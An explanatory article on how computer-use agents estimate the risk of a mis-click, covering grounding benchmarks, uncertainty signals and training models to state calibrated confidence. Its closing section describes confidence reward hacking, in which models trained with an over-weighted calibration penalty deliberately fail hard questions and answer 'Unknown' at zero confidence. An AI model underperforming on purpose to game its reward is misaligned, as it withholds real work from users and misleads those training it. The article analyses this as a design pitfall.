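# Estimating and acting on click uncertainty in computer-use agents: confidence, zooming, second checks and asking before high-stakes clicks

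## How does an agent choose where to click, and how can the click go wrong?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A user gives it a task in words, such as clearing the newsletters out of an inbox, and the agent works through it in small steps. At each step, a program takes a screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The model's output names the next action, such as typing certain words, scrolling down or clicking at a certain position. Because the agent works from the picture on the screen, it needs no special connection to the software, and the same agent can handle a mail program, a spreadsheet and an online shop. But much of its work depends on the pair of numbers that gives each click's position, and if they are wrong,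 the agent clicks whatever is at that position instead.

Researchers call the step from words to screen position graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. It is a narrower skill than planning, and an agent with the right plan can still press the wrong button.

### From an instruction to a click

Suppose a mail program fills a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Each row shows one message and has two icons at its right end, Archive and Delete. Each icon is 24 pixels square, and the gap between them is 8 pixels. The user has told the agent to archive a message from the landlord.

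The agent first turns the task into an instruction about a single element, such as "the Archive icon in the landlord's row". The model receives this instruction along with the screenshot. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, the image encoder cuts the screenshot into patches 16 pixels on a side and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, the unit that the rest of the model processes. One token therefore covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *AdaGround*), which is larger than the Archive icon. On larger screens, software often shrinks the screenshot before the model receives it. This shrinks the icon too, which is part of why small targets are hard.

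The model then writes a position. Wang and colleagues prompt the model for the centre of the element as a pair (x, y), and Qwen3-VL gives both numbers on a grid from 0 to 1,000 that spans the image, whatever its size. In *GroundAnything*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead gave their model 1,000 dedicated coordinate tokens, while in *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model predict a box and then click its centre.

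Ordinary code converts the answer to pixels. It multiplies x by the screen width, divides by 1,000 and rounds down, then does the same for y with the height. In the mail list, the landlord's Archive icon runs horizontally from pixel 1800 to 1824 and the Delete icon from 1832 to 1856. The centre of Archive is at pixel (1812, 540), so the ideal answer is (944, 500). The operating system receives a click at the converted pixel and delivers it to the control there, without checking it against the instruction. If x is 955 instead of 944, the click lands at pixel 1833, just inside Delete.

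Researchers score such a prediction with the point-in-box test. A click is correct if it falls inside the target box, a rectangle that an annotator has drawn around the correct element. *GUI-Libra* (2026) and most other work on grounding use this test. A click anywhere in the box around the Archive icon gets full credit, while a click one pixel outside it gets zero, the same as a click in the opposite corner of the screen.

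### Three ways to miss

In a near miss, the model picks the right element but gets the coordinate slightly wrong. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) describes how such an error can land the click on a neighbouring control. In the mail list, an x between 951 and 954 falls in the gap between the icons, where a click might do nothing or open the letter. A click just past the gap hits the next icon and removes the letter.

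An agent can also click the exact centre of a similar but wrong element, such as the Delete icon, or the Archive icon one row down. The risk is greater in professional software, where an agent may need knowledge of the field to tell similar controls apart (*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, 2026).

Sometimes the target is not visible on the screen. The landlord's letter may be further down the list, or a pop-up window may cover it. Any click would then be wrong, so the correct output is no click. Many models never do this. Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 54 instructions whose target was missing from the screenshot, and in a single ordinary pass both models returned a position every time. In the mail list, that position could easily be the Archive icon of a different letter.

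The three failures call for different remedies. A sharper view of the icons can correct a ten-pixel miss, but it helps much less when the model has mistaken one row for another, and it doesn't help when the letter the model is looking for isn't there.

### What makes a confidence score good

An agent could avoid some of these wrong clicks if it could estimate how likely each click is to be correct. A confidence score is any number meant to rise with that likelihood. The model may state it in words, or a program may compute it from the model's output or inner workings. An uncertainty score is meant to fall as the likelihood rises.

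An invented example shows the difference between two easily confused properties of such scores. A model makes ten clicks. It gives five of them a confidence of 99%, and all five hit their targets. It gives the other five a confidence of 95%, but only one hits.

An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often its clicks are correct. About 95% of the clicks with 95% confidence should hit, but here only 20% do. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The 99% group has a gap of 1 point and the 95% group a gap of 75 points. Each holds half the clicks, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.38. This is very poor, since perfect calibration would give an ECE of 0.

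Yet the same scores do very well at ranking wrong clicks as more uncertain than correct ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this as the chance that a random wrong click is scored as more uncertain than a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six correct clicks and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The wrong click has the lower confidence in 20 of them and the other four are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

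Conversely, a model's confidence can be right on average but useless for choosing which clicks to hold back. A model that gives every click a confidence of 60%, and hits the target six times in ten, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

In selective prediction, the agent acts only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise declines or hands over the decision. With a threshold of 97%, the first model makes five clicks, all correct, and withholds one good click along with the four bad ones. But an engineer who trusted the stated confidence and thought 90% was safe enough would let all ten clicks through, including the four misses. Good ranking makes a good threshold possible, but finding it requires either calibrated scores or a set of test clicks with known answers.

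Abstention is the broader term for not clicking because the target is absent, the instruction is unclear or the click is too uncertain.

In practice, uncertainty scores that rank errors well can still be poorly calibrated. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, compared 27 ways of scoring uncertainty in grounding models. Methods that use the model's internal activations were often the best at ranking errors. On some of the harder test sets, several of them still had an ECE above 0.40, even after a correction step meant to calibrate them. Kumar and colleagues treat error detection and calibration as separate goals, and the choice of method depends on which one the agent needs.

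### The benchmarks

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from four collections of screenshots and instructions. Wang and colleagues give the number of instructions in each collection and, for three of the collections, the median length of the target's shorter side.

| Benchmark | Screens | Instructions | Typical target | High score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | Phone, desktop and web | 1,272 | 85 pixels | 97.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
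| ScreenSpot-Pro | Professional desktop software, up to 5120 × 2880 | 1,581 | 24 pixels | 93.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OSWorld-G | Desktop, 1920 × 1080 | 564, of which 54 have no target on screen | Mixed, down to slider handles a few pixels wide | 86.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| UI-Vision (element grounding) | 83 desktop applications | 5,479 | 26 pixels | 70.0% (Qwen-UI-Agent-27B) |

ScreenSpot-v2 is an easier benchmark than ScreenSpot-Pro. *SeeClick* (2024) introduced the original ScreenSpot, and version 2 corrects wrong labels and ambiguous instructions while keeping the same size, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025). *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) covers programs for coding, media production, engineering design and scientific analysis, along with office software and operating systems. A 24-by-24-pixel square takes up about 0.007% of a 3840-by-2160 screen.

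UI-Vision's targets are nearly the same size, but its instructions vary. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) lists the three kinds of instruction as basic, functional and spatial. For the mail list, a basic instruction might be "the Archive icon", a functional one "the button that takes this letter out of the inbox without deleting it", and a spatial one "the icon to the left of Delete".

Yu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at a high reasoning setting. It missed about one click in 47 on ScreenSpot-v2 and one in 15 on ScreenSpot-Pro. If misses were independent and occurred at the ScreenSpot-v2 rate, about a third of 20-click tasks would contain at least one.

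Models score lower on UI-Vision than on ScreenSpot-Pro. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* lists 70.0% for Qwen-UI-Agent-27B, a model built for operating interfaces, and 68.0% for the general model Qwen 3.7 Plus. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 reached 68.6% when Fu and colleagues let it examine enlarged crops before clicking. Smaller open models show the same drop. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (November 2026) reports that its focusing method scores 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 44.7% on UI-Vision.

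OSWorld-G scores from different groups may not be comparable. Some groups use the original instructions and others use a reworded set. Fu and colleagues leave out the 54 instructions that have no target, whereas Wang and colleagues include them and give credit on them only if the model abstains. A model that always clicks therefore cannot score above 90.4% under Wang and colleagues' rule.

Click accuracy has risen quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, hit 0.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. Kumar and colleagues measured 36.7% for GPT-5.4 in June 2026, and two months later Fu and colleagues reported 74.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single plain click. Differences in prompts and permitted image size between tests may explain part of these gains. Research on uncertainty tends to trail the best models. The four open models that Kumar and colleagues used to compare 27 methods hit between 27% and 58% of the targets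 in ScreenSpot-Pro. A score that picks out errors well when half the clicks are wrong may do better or worse when only one in fifteen is, and only a test on the newer model can show which.

None of the four benchmarks records what a wrong click would have done. Each entry contains a screenshot, an instruction and, where there is a target, its location. Two models could both score 95% on a thousand mail lists even if all of one model's misses landed in the gap between the icons and all of the other's landed on Delete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong click can trigger a possibly irreversible action, but no accuracy figure in the table measures how often an agent would delete, send or pay by mistake.

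Kumar and colleagues grade misses by dividing the distance between the click and the centre of the target by the square root of the target box's area. They reason that an agent can often recover from a small slip, whereas pressing an unrelated control could set off an action nobody asked for. That seems reasonable for a button with empty space around it, but in the mail list it gives the more harmful miss the lower score. The slip from pixel 1812 to 1833 scores 0.9 and deletes the landlord's letter, while a click 400 pixels to the left, on the subject line of the same row, scores 16.7 and only opens it.

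## Which signals reveal that a click is likely to miss?

When a model answers (955, 500) instead of (944, 500), nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong, so any warning has to come from how the model produced it. A program can check the probabilities the model assigned to the digits, ask for the same click several times, inspect the model's internal activations, or ask the model how sure it is. Some of these signals work much better than others, and some are unavailable to anyone using a model through a vendor's API.

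### Probabilities of the digits

Most language models split numbers into digits, according to the *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), so 944 becomes three tokens: "9", "4" and "4". Before generating each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest confidence scores average or multiply the probabilities of the tokens the model picked. Others use entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. These scores take almost no extra computation, but they require software that exposes the token probabilities.

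Besides the coordinates, an answer contains brackets, labels and other formatting, which the model writes with near certainty whether or not the click is right. On ScreenSpot-v2, *Learning from Reliable Negatives* found that 78.1% of the non-coordinate tokens had a probability above 0.9, while 71.5% of the coordinate tokens were below 0.6. Averaging over the whole answer therefore hides the model's uncertainty about the coordinates. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that on ScreenSpot-Pro, the tokens of the open model MAI-UI-8B had an average probability of 0.94, but only 49% of its clicks hit the target.

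A program can fix this by reading only the digits. A harder problem is that token probabilities don't account for distance. The numbers 199 and 200 differ in all three digits, yet they are one step apart on the 1,000-step grid, or about two pixels on the mail list's 1,920-pixel-wide screen. A model split evenly between them gives "1" and "2" a probability of 50% each as the first digit. This looks very uncertain, although both answers would usually hit the same icon. A model split evenly between 944, the centre of Archive, and 955, just inside the near edge of Delete, is certain of the 9 and uncertain only about the second digit. If the other digits are certain, the average entropy over all six digits is 0.12 in both cases.

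Giving every coordinate value its own token doesn't solve this, because each value is then a separate category, and 199 is no closer to 200 than to 900 (*Hi-Token*, 2026).

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, tried to account for the numerical distance between digits. They reasoned that if "6" is the best digit, "5" and "7" should have higher logits than "1" or "9", so the ten logits should rise to a single peak and then fall. Their Peak Sharpness Score (PSS) is calculated for the digit that most affects the coordinate. It takes the average slope of the logits from "0" up to the peak and from the peak down to "9", weights each slope by its length, and multiplies the result by the height of the peak and a constant.

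The formula doesn't do quite what the reasoning asks for. An average slope depends only on its two end points, so the digits in between cancel out. For any peak from "1" to "8", the published formula reduces to

PSS = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

where m is the height of the peak and v₀ and v₉ are the logits of "0" and "9". A model torn between "4" and "5" can therefore get the same score as one torn between "4" and "8".

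Tao and colleagues tested the score on the original ScreenSpot. For UGround-V1-2B, a small grounding model, it averaged 0.52 on correct clicks, 0.43 on near misses and 0.25 on other misses. For the general model Qwen2-VL-7B, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Scores also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of roughly 0.3. Statistical tests distinguished other misses from correct clicks, but not near misses from correct clicks. Tao and colleagues conclude that in a near miss the model has usually recognised the right element but clicked slightly off it. That explanation is plausible. The failure to distinguish near misses is a problem for the mail list, where clicking Delete instead of Archive is a near miss.

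Li and colleagues weighted each digit's entropy by its place value, so the hundreds digit counts 100 times as much as the units digit. Compared with equal weights, this raised the AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro from 0.85 to 0.86, from 0.76 to 0.79 and from 0.88 to 0.90 for their three main models. The method requires a model that writes coordinates on a fixed scale, with each digit as a separate token.

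Place value is only a rough measure of distance. In the example above, the weighted entropy is 0.31 for the harmless doubt between 199 and 200, but 0.03 for the doubt between Archive and Delete. The method works on average because doubt about the hundreds digit usually means doubt between distant parts of the screen. Accordingly, it detected large misses better than small ones, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 for misses of 150 pixels or more and 0.71 to 0.79 for misses under 50 pixels. For those small misses, equal weights did better for two of the three models.

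Some models choose where to click without writing the coordinates as digits. *PixelOne* (2026) scores each 32-by-32-pixel square of the screen and then the pixels within the best square, all in one pass. A program could use these scores to add up the probability near the chosen point, so that two answers one pixel apart would both count toward confidence in the same click.

### Agreement among repeated answers

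A model can also sample each token according to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. If ten clicks sampled this way land in the same place, the model is probably more certain than if they scatter. This works through any API that allows repeated calls, since the program needs only the clicks, but every sample adds to the cost.

Averaging the positions of the samples works badly. In one comparison in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, the average position hit the target 55.0% of the time, while a sample picked at random hit it 67.0% of the time. If some samples land on Archive and others on Delete, the average can fall in the gap between the two buttons.

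*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents GUI-RC, a method that samples 64 answers from the model and combines them by voting. Each answer adds one vote to every pixel inside its predicted box, or inside a 50-pixel square around the predicted point if the model gives only a point. GUI-RC then finds the areas with the most votes and clicks the centre of the largest one.

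The vote helped models that predict boxes. It raised OS-Atlas-Base-7B from 80.8% to 83.6% on ScreenSpot-v2, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 19.8% to 24.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Models that predict points gained less than one percentage point on either benchmark, and one got worse on ScreenSpot-Pro. Du and colleagues suggest that the artificial squares misrepresent the region the model is targeting.

This could happen in the mail list. Suppose half of the 64 clicks land on the centre of Archive and half on the centre of Delete, 32 pixels away. The two groups of squares overlap in a strip 18 pixels wide. That strip gets all 64 votes, and its centre lies in the gap between Archive and Delete. A program that used the vote count as a confidence score would record perfect agreement.

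Du and colleagues used agreement to choose a better click but did not test whether low agreement predicts a miss. Later work does test this, including *SafeGround* (2026), which calculates an uncertainty score from how the samples are spread over regions of the screen. Kumar and colleagues count the separate clusters of clicks among five samples, but they too use a tolerance of 50 pixels, so clicks split between two neighbouring icons can count as agreement.

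A related method varies the model's input instead of relying on randomness in its output. Kumar and colleagues reworded each instruction three times, and separately altered the screenshot with stronger colours, noise or heavier compression. A click that moves between versions suggests that the model has not reliably located the target.

### Hidden states, attention and stated confidence

At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Kumar and colleagues average the last layer's hidden states and use the result in two ways, one of which is as input to a probe, a small classifier that learns from clicks with known outcomes to tell hits from misses. Their simplest probe, SEP, is a logistic regression, and a slightly larger one, SAPLMA, is a small neural network.

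The other way is a density measure, based on the distance between a new click's hidden state and those of past correct clicks. Used alone, this distance was close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.58. Hidden states differ for many reasons unrelated to the click, and subtracting the distance to a general background group raised the AUROCs to between 0.68 and 0.86. Both approaches need access to the model's internals and a set of labelled clicks.

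Attention maps record how much weight the model gives each earlier token when it generates a new one. Scores based on these maps lower the confidence assigned to a token that relies heavily on uncertain earlier ones. For example, if the model was unsure of a coordinate's first digit and gave it heavy weight when generating the second, these scores also treat the second digit as less certain. This method needs no labelled clicks, but the program must capture the maps while the model runs.

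The last option is to ask the model how confident it is. It can give a number along with its click or in a separate step, which works through any API. Alternatively, the program can show the model its own answer and read the probability it assigns to the word "True", which again requires token probabilities. Models not trained for this can do very badly. When Li and colleagues asked their three models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 on ScreenSpot-Pro, the AUROCs were 0.40, 0.42 and 0.46, all worse than guessing.

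### The Argus benchmark

Argus, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of these signals. It covers 27 methods and four open models. Two of the models are general (Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version), and two specialize in operating interfaces (UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B). Kumar and colleagues ran each model on ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision. They used a fifth of each dataset to train probes and fit other settings, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

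The table takes the best method of each family in each combination, and gives its lowest and highest AUROC across the 16.

| Signal | What it needs | AUROC of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Model internals and labelled clicks | 0.76–0.89 |
| Agreement, mostly combined with token probabilities | Several samples, usually token probabilities | 0.70–0.87 |
| Attention maps | Model internals | 0.69–0.85 |
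| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.66–0.87 |
| Agreement among samples | Several samples, for some versions token probabilities | 0.51–0.82 |
| Reworded instructions or altered screenshots | Several calls | 0.57–0.77 |
| Stated confidence | A number in the reply or an extra call, for one version token probabilities | 0.52–0.72 |

Hidden-state methods came first in 13 of the 16 combinations. They were also the most consistent, and even their worst result was well above guessing. But the size of their lead depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the best probe scored 0.883 and the product of token probabilities scored 0.873, so the probe was hardly worth the extra work. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on the same screenshots, the probe scored 0.881 and the product scored 0.766.

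Agreement among samples was less dependable. A model that repeats the same mistake in every sample looks confident by this measure. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best version of the measure scored 0.82 with the smaller Qwen model but 0.51 with the larger one, which is no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues ran the larger model in a compressed form, so its size may not be the only cause. The measure was also weak for POINTS-GUI-G-8B, the most accurate of the four models, never exceeding 0.68.

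The token-probability scores in Argus cover the whole answer, including its formatting. Kumar and colleagues did not test entropy restricted to the coordinate digits, and Li and colleagues did not test hidden-state methods. Hidden-state methods may therefore outperform the best digit-based score by less than the table suggests.

Far fewer methods are available for closed models. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same four datasets, but could use only eight methods because the vendors' interfaces did not provide token probabilities, hidden states or attention maps. The fraction of sampled clicks that landed near the ordinary click ranked first in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and stated confidence ranked first in the other six. The best AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4, from 0.62 to 0.73 for Claude and from 0.79 to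 0.97 for Gemini.

Gemini's 0.97 came from stated confidence on ScreenSpot-v2. Its answers fell into two groups. Of the 125 low-risk clicks, 95.2% hit, and of the 148 clicks with the highest possible risk score, 2.0% hit. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a genuine signal. However, Gemini hit only 44.7% of the targets on this easy benchmark, against 87.0% for GPT-5.4, and it sometimes mixed two coordinate scales in one answer. The 0.97 may partly reflect the detection of answers that had gone wrong altogether, which is easier than detecting a click on the wrong icon.

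### Does the best signal stay the best?

To test whether developers can safely look up the winning method and use it, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC in each combination and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

Among the open models, the rankings largely agreed, with a mean correlation of 0.705 over all 120 pairs of model-dataset combinations. The mean was 0.79 for pairs with the same model but different datasets, and 0.69 for pairs with the same dataset but different models. A method that works for one model on office software will therefore probably work for that model on engineering software too.

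This agreement disappeared between open and closed models. Kumar and colleagues compared each vendor's model with the larger Qwen model on the eight methods that both allow, and found a mean correlation of +0.08. Individual results ranged from +0.88, for Claude on UI-Vision, to −0.76, for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-G, where the ranking was nearly reversed. The mean is uncertain because there were only 12 comparisons (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.37). The short list of methods does not explain the low correlation, because the open models still agreed with one another on the same eight methods, with a mean of +0.62. The closed models hardly agreed with one another either (+0.13). Results from an open model are therefore a poor guide to choosing a signal for a closed one.

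### Finding misses and ranking how far they miss

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether a score that detects misses can separate small misses from large ones. They measured only the wrong clicks, using their size-adjusted miss distance on a logarithmic scale so that a few very large misses would not dominate the result. A good score should rank the farthest misses first.

The best method for detecting misses was also the best at ranking them by distance in only two of the 16 open combinations. For the larger Qwen model on ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, a hidden-state probe was best at detecting misses and an attention method was best at ranking them. The same method was best at both in nine of the 12 closed combinations, but with only eight methods to compare instead of 27, the same one is more likely to come first on both.

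The slip onto Delete is only a mild miss by that distance, so the distance is the wrong basis for choosing a signal in the mail list. An agent that can delete, send or pay needs a score that detects misses of any size, especially near ones. A high AUROC over all clicks doesn't guarantee this, because a score can do well by detecting far misses, as the place-value weights show. A developer should therefore compute AUROC separately for clicks that land on a neighbouring control.

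### Choosing a signal

With full access to a model, the best starting point is a logistic regression on its hidden states, trained on labelled clicks, preferably from the software that the agent will use. Without labelled clicks, a developer can start with the entropy of the coordinate digits, which takes almost no extra computation and predicts misses reasonably well on the open models that Li and colleagues tested. This entropy is also a useful baseline for judging whether the regression is worth building.

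Two possible signals are available through an API: the share of sampled clicks that land near the model's ordinary click, and the model's stated confidence. The distance that counts as "near" should be smaller than the distance between neighbouring controls. In the mail list, it would have to be under 32 pixels to separate the centres of Archive and Delete. Combining two signals is worth trying, but when Kumar and colleagues tested simple averages of two scores on closed models, the averages beat the best single method in only 10 of 36 cases.

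Either way, the developer has to test the signal again whenever the model changes. This gets harder as models improve, because there are fewer mistakes to test on. GPT-6 Astra misses about one click in 15 on ScreenSpot-Pro, so 300 labelled clicks of that difficulty would contain only about 20 misses. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on such a set has a margin of error of about ±0.12. That is precise enough to show that the signal is better than chance, but not to choose between methods with scores as close as 0.74 for sampling and 0.71 for stated confidence, the results for GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

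## Can training make a model's stated confidence trustworthy?

A confidence number written beside the click would be the most convenient signal, because it takes a few extra tokens and works through any API. Most grounding models give poor numbers when asked. The HyperClick paper, which introduces a grounding model trained to state its confidence, tested this on ScreenSpot-Pro. Seven other models each gave a click and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the paper reports the share of clicks above a given confidence that were correct. It calls this average precision, after a measure used in object detection. The table shows four of the seven models, then the two sizes of HyperClick.

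| Model | All clicks correct | Correct at 50% confidence or more | Correct at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3% | 29.5% | 30.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2% | 37.6% | 40.4% |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 78.7% |

When UI-TARS-1.5 stated at least 95% confidence, it was right about 40% of the time. Raising the confidence threshold hardly helped any of the first four models, so their stated confidence was of little use for ranking clicks, as well as too high. Token probabilities can also be far too high, as they were for MAI-UI-8B on the same benchmark.

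Ordinary training contributes to overconfidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this scoring doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or a confident mistake from a hesitant one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) goes further, deriving overconfidence as a structural consequence of rewarding whole answers for correctness alone.

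### How HyperClick learns to state a number

HyperClick is a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to output a click point followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. Training began with examples the base model had already answered correctly, partly to teach this format. Reinforcement learning followed, with one reward for a correct click and another for a suitable confidence.

The correctness reward is the point-in-box test, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The confidence reward compares the stated number with a target T that depends on where the click landed. Outside the target box, T is 0. Inside, it follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve,

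T = exp(−½[(dx/σₓ)² + (dy/σᵧ)²])

where dx and dy are the distances from the centre of the box. In the best-performing version, σₓ is a quarter of the box's width and σᵧ a quarter of its height. T is therefore 1 at the centre and 0.14 at the middle of an edge. The confidence reward is 1 − (stated confidence − T)².

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the usual algorithm for training with such rewards, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

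Suppose the model samples four answers for the 24-pixel Archive icon in the mail list, with σ equal to 6 pixels, and the total reward is the sum of the two rewards.

| Click lands on | Stated confidence | T | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, at the centre | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.99 | +0.98 |
| Archive, 6 pixels to the right | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.91 | +0.88 |
| Delete | 0.20 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.41 |
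| Delete | 0.90 | 0 | 0.19 | −1.45 |

Training discourages both clicks on Delete, but it discourages the confident one much more. Over many such groups, the model should learn to click Archive more often and to state low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

This only works if some of the samples have low confidence values. GRPO learns from the confidence values that the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes. If all four answers had come with a confidence of 0.90, nothing in the group would have shown that 0.20 earns a higher reward on a miss.

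### What the training achieved

HyperClick-7B hit 93.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2 and 48.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a published score of 26.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but little of the improvement came from the confidence reward. A version trained with the correctness reward but not the confidence reward reached 47.7%, about eight fewer correct clicks out of 1,581. This suggests that learning to state confidence did not reduce accuracy here.

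The stated confidence improved far more. HyperClick-7B was right on 78.7% of clicks where it stated at least 95% confidence, compared with 48.2% of all clicks. That makes the confidence useful as a filter, but an agent with this threshold would have to decline, or get help with, at least 39% of its clicks on this benchmark. Correct clicks above the threshold can't exceed 48.2% of all clicks, so at most 61% of clicks can pass (48.2 divided by 78.7).

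HyperClick's stated confidence is still too high. Clicks it rated at 95% or more should miss at most one time in 20, but they missed about one time in five. The choice of training examples may be part of the reason. The developers picked instructions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong in its ordinary answer but right in at least one of eight further attempts. ScreenSpot-Pro has many targets that a model of this size might never find, however many times it tried, and HyperClick had little training in giving low confidence on targets like those.

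The developers also tested whether the confidence depends on the point or only on the instruction. They inserted chosen coordinates into the model's answer and had the model continue with a confidence. In the few heatmaps they show, confidence is high around the correct element and low or near zero elsewhere. A developer could do the same in the mail list to get one confidence for the centre of Archive and another for the centre of Delete. The heatmaps are too few to establish whether those two numbers reliably differ for neighbouring icons.

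### A confidence of 72% can mean a hit rate of 90%

Even a perfectly trained HyperClick would not state the probability that its click is correct. With a squared-error reward, the best number to state is the average of the target, and T averages less than the hit rate:

best stated confidence = probability of a hit × average T among the hits

Ten clicks on 24-pixel icons might look equally uncertain to the model. Suppose one misses and nine hit, with three hits at the centre of the icon, three 4 pixels to one side and three 6 pixels to one side. The training targets for these hits are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.61, which average 0.80, so the best confidence to state for each of the ten clicks is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. A user who wanted clicks to be right 90% of the time and set the threshold at 0.90 would block all ten, even though nine of them hit.

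The score can still rank clicks well. If hits are spread around the centre similarly across instructions, the average T among hits is nearly constant. The stated number is then the hit probability multiplied by a fixed factor, which leaves the order of the clicks, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Clicks near an edge get lower numbers, but this is often sensible, since a click 10 pixels from the centre of Archive is close to missing it. Token probabilities detect near misses poorly.

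The score can also rank clicks in the wrong order. A click that is certain to land on Archive, but 10 pixels off-centre, has a target of 0.25. A click that is equally likely to land on the exact centre of Archive or on the wrong icon has an average target of 0.50. The riskier click gets the higher score, which is the wrong ranking for an agent about to delete something or make a payment.

There are two ways to make stated confidence match the actual hit rate. One is to keep HyperClick's training and correct its output afterwards, using labelled clicks to measure how often clicks at each stated level are right. The other is to drop the bell curve and train with a target of 1 for any hit and 0 for any miss. HyperClick tested this second version and reports 47.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, half a point less than with the curve. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show which target gives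 better confidence scores. Still, half a point of accuracy seems a small loss for a score trained to match the actual hit rate.

### When a wrong answer pays

Damani and colleagues proved that their training method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives a model an incentive both to answer correctly and to state its confidence accurately. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that outcome and the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of exactly p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

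The balance between the correctness reward and the calibration penalty matters because a model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR this earns 0, which is never better than the p² that an honest attempt earns on average when its chance of being correct is p. If the penalty counted double, an honest attempt would earn 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, so the model would score better by failing on purpose at tasks it finds hard.

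Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and demonstrate it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on text questions, including a set with some of the necessary source passages removed. On the hard questions in that set, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness only, 20.3% with the RLCR reward and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. On the easy questions, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy less steeply, from 62.7% to 53.0%. Some of the affected models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but did no visible harm on another, so the absence of harm on one dataset is weak evidence that the penalty will be harmless on the next.

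HyperClick's reward passes this test if its two parts count equally. Suppose the model would hit an icon three times in ten, always at the centre. An honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.30 earns an average of 0.30 for correctness and 0.79 for confidence, or 1.09 in total. A deliberate miss with a confidence of zero earns exactly 1. The honest attempt is at least as good for any hit rate and any spread of clicks, because the variance of T never exceeds the hit rate. If the confidence reward is doubled, the deliberate miss becomes the better choice, earning 2 against 1.88. With no correctness reward, a deliberate miss earns the maximum reward, and Tan and colleagues saw accuracy fall to nearly zero in the text version of that experiment.

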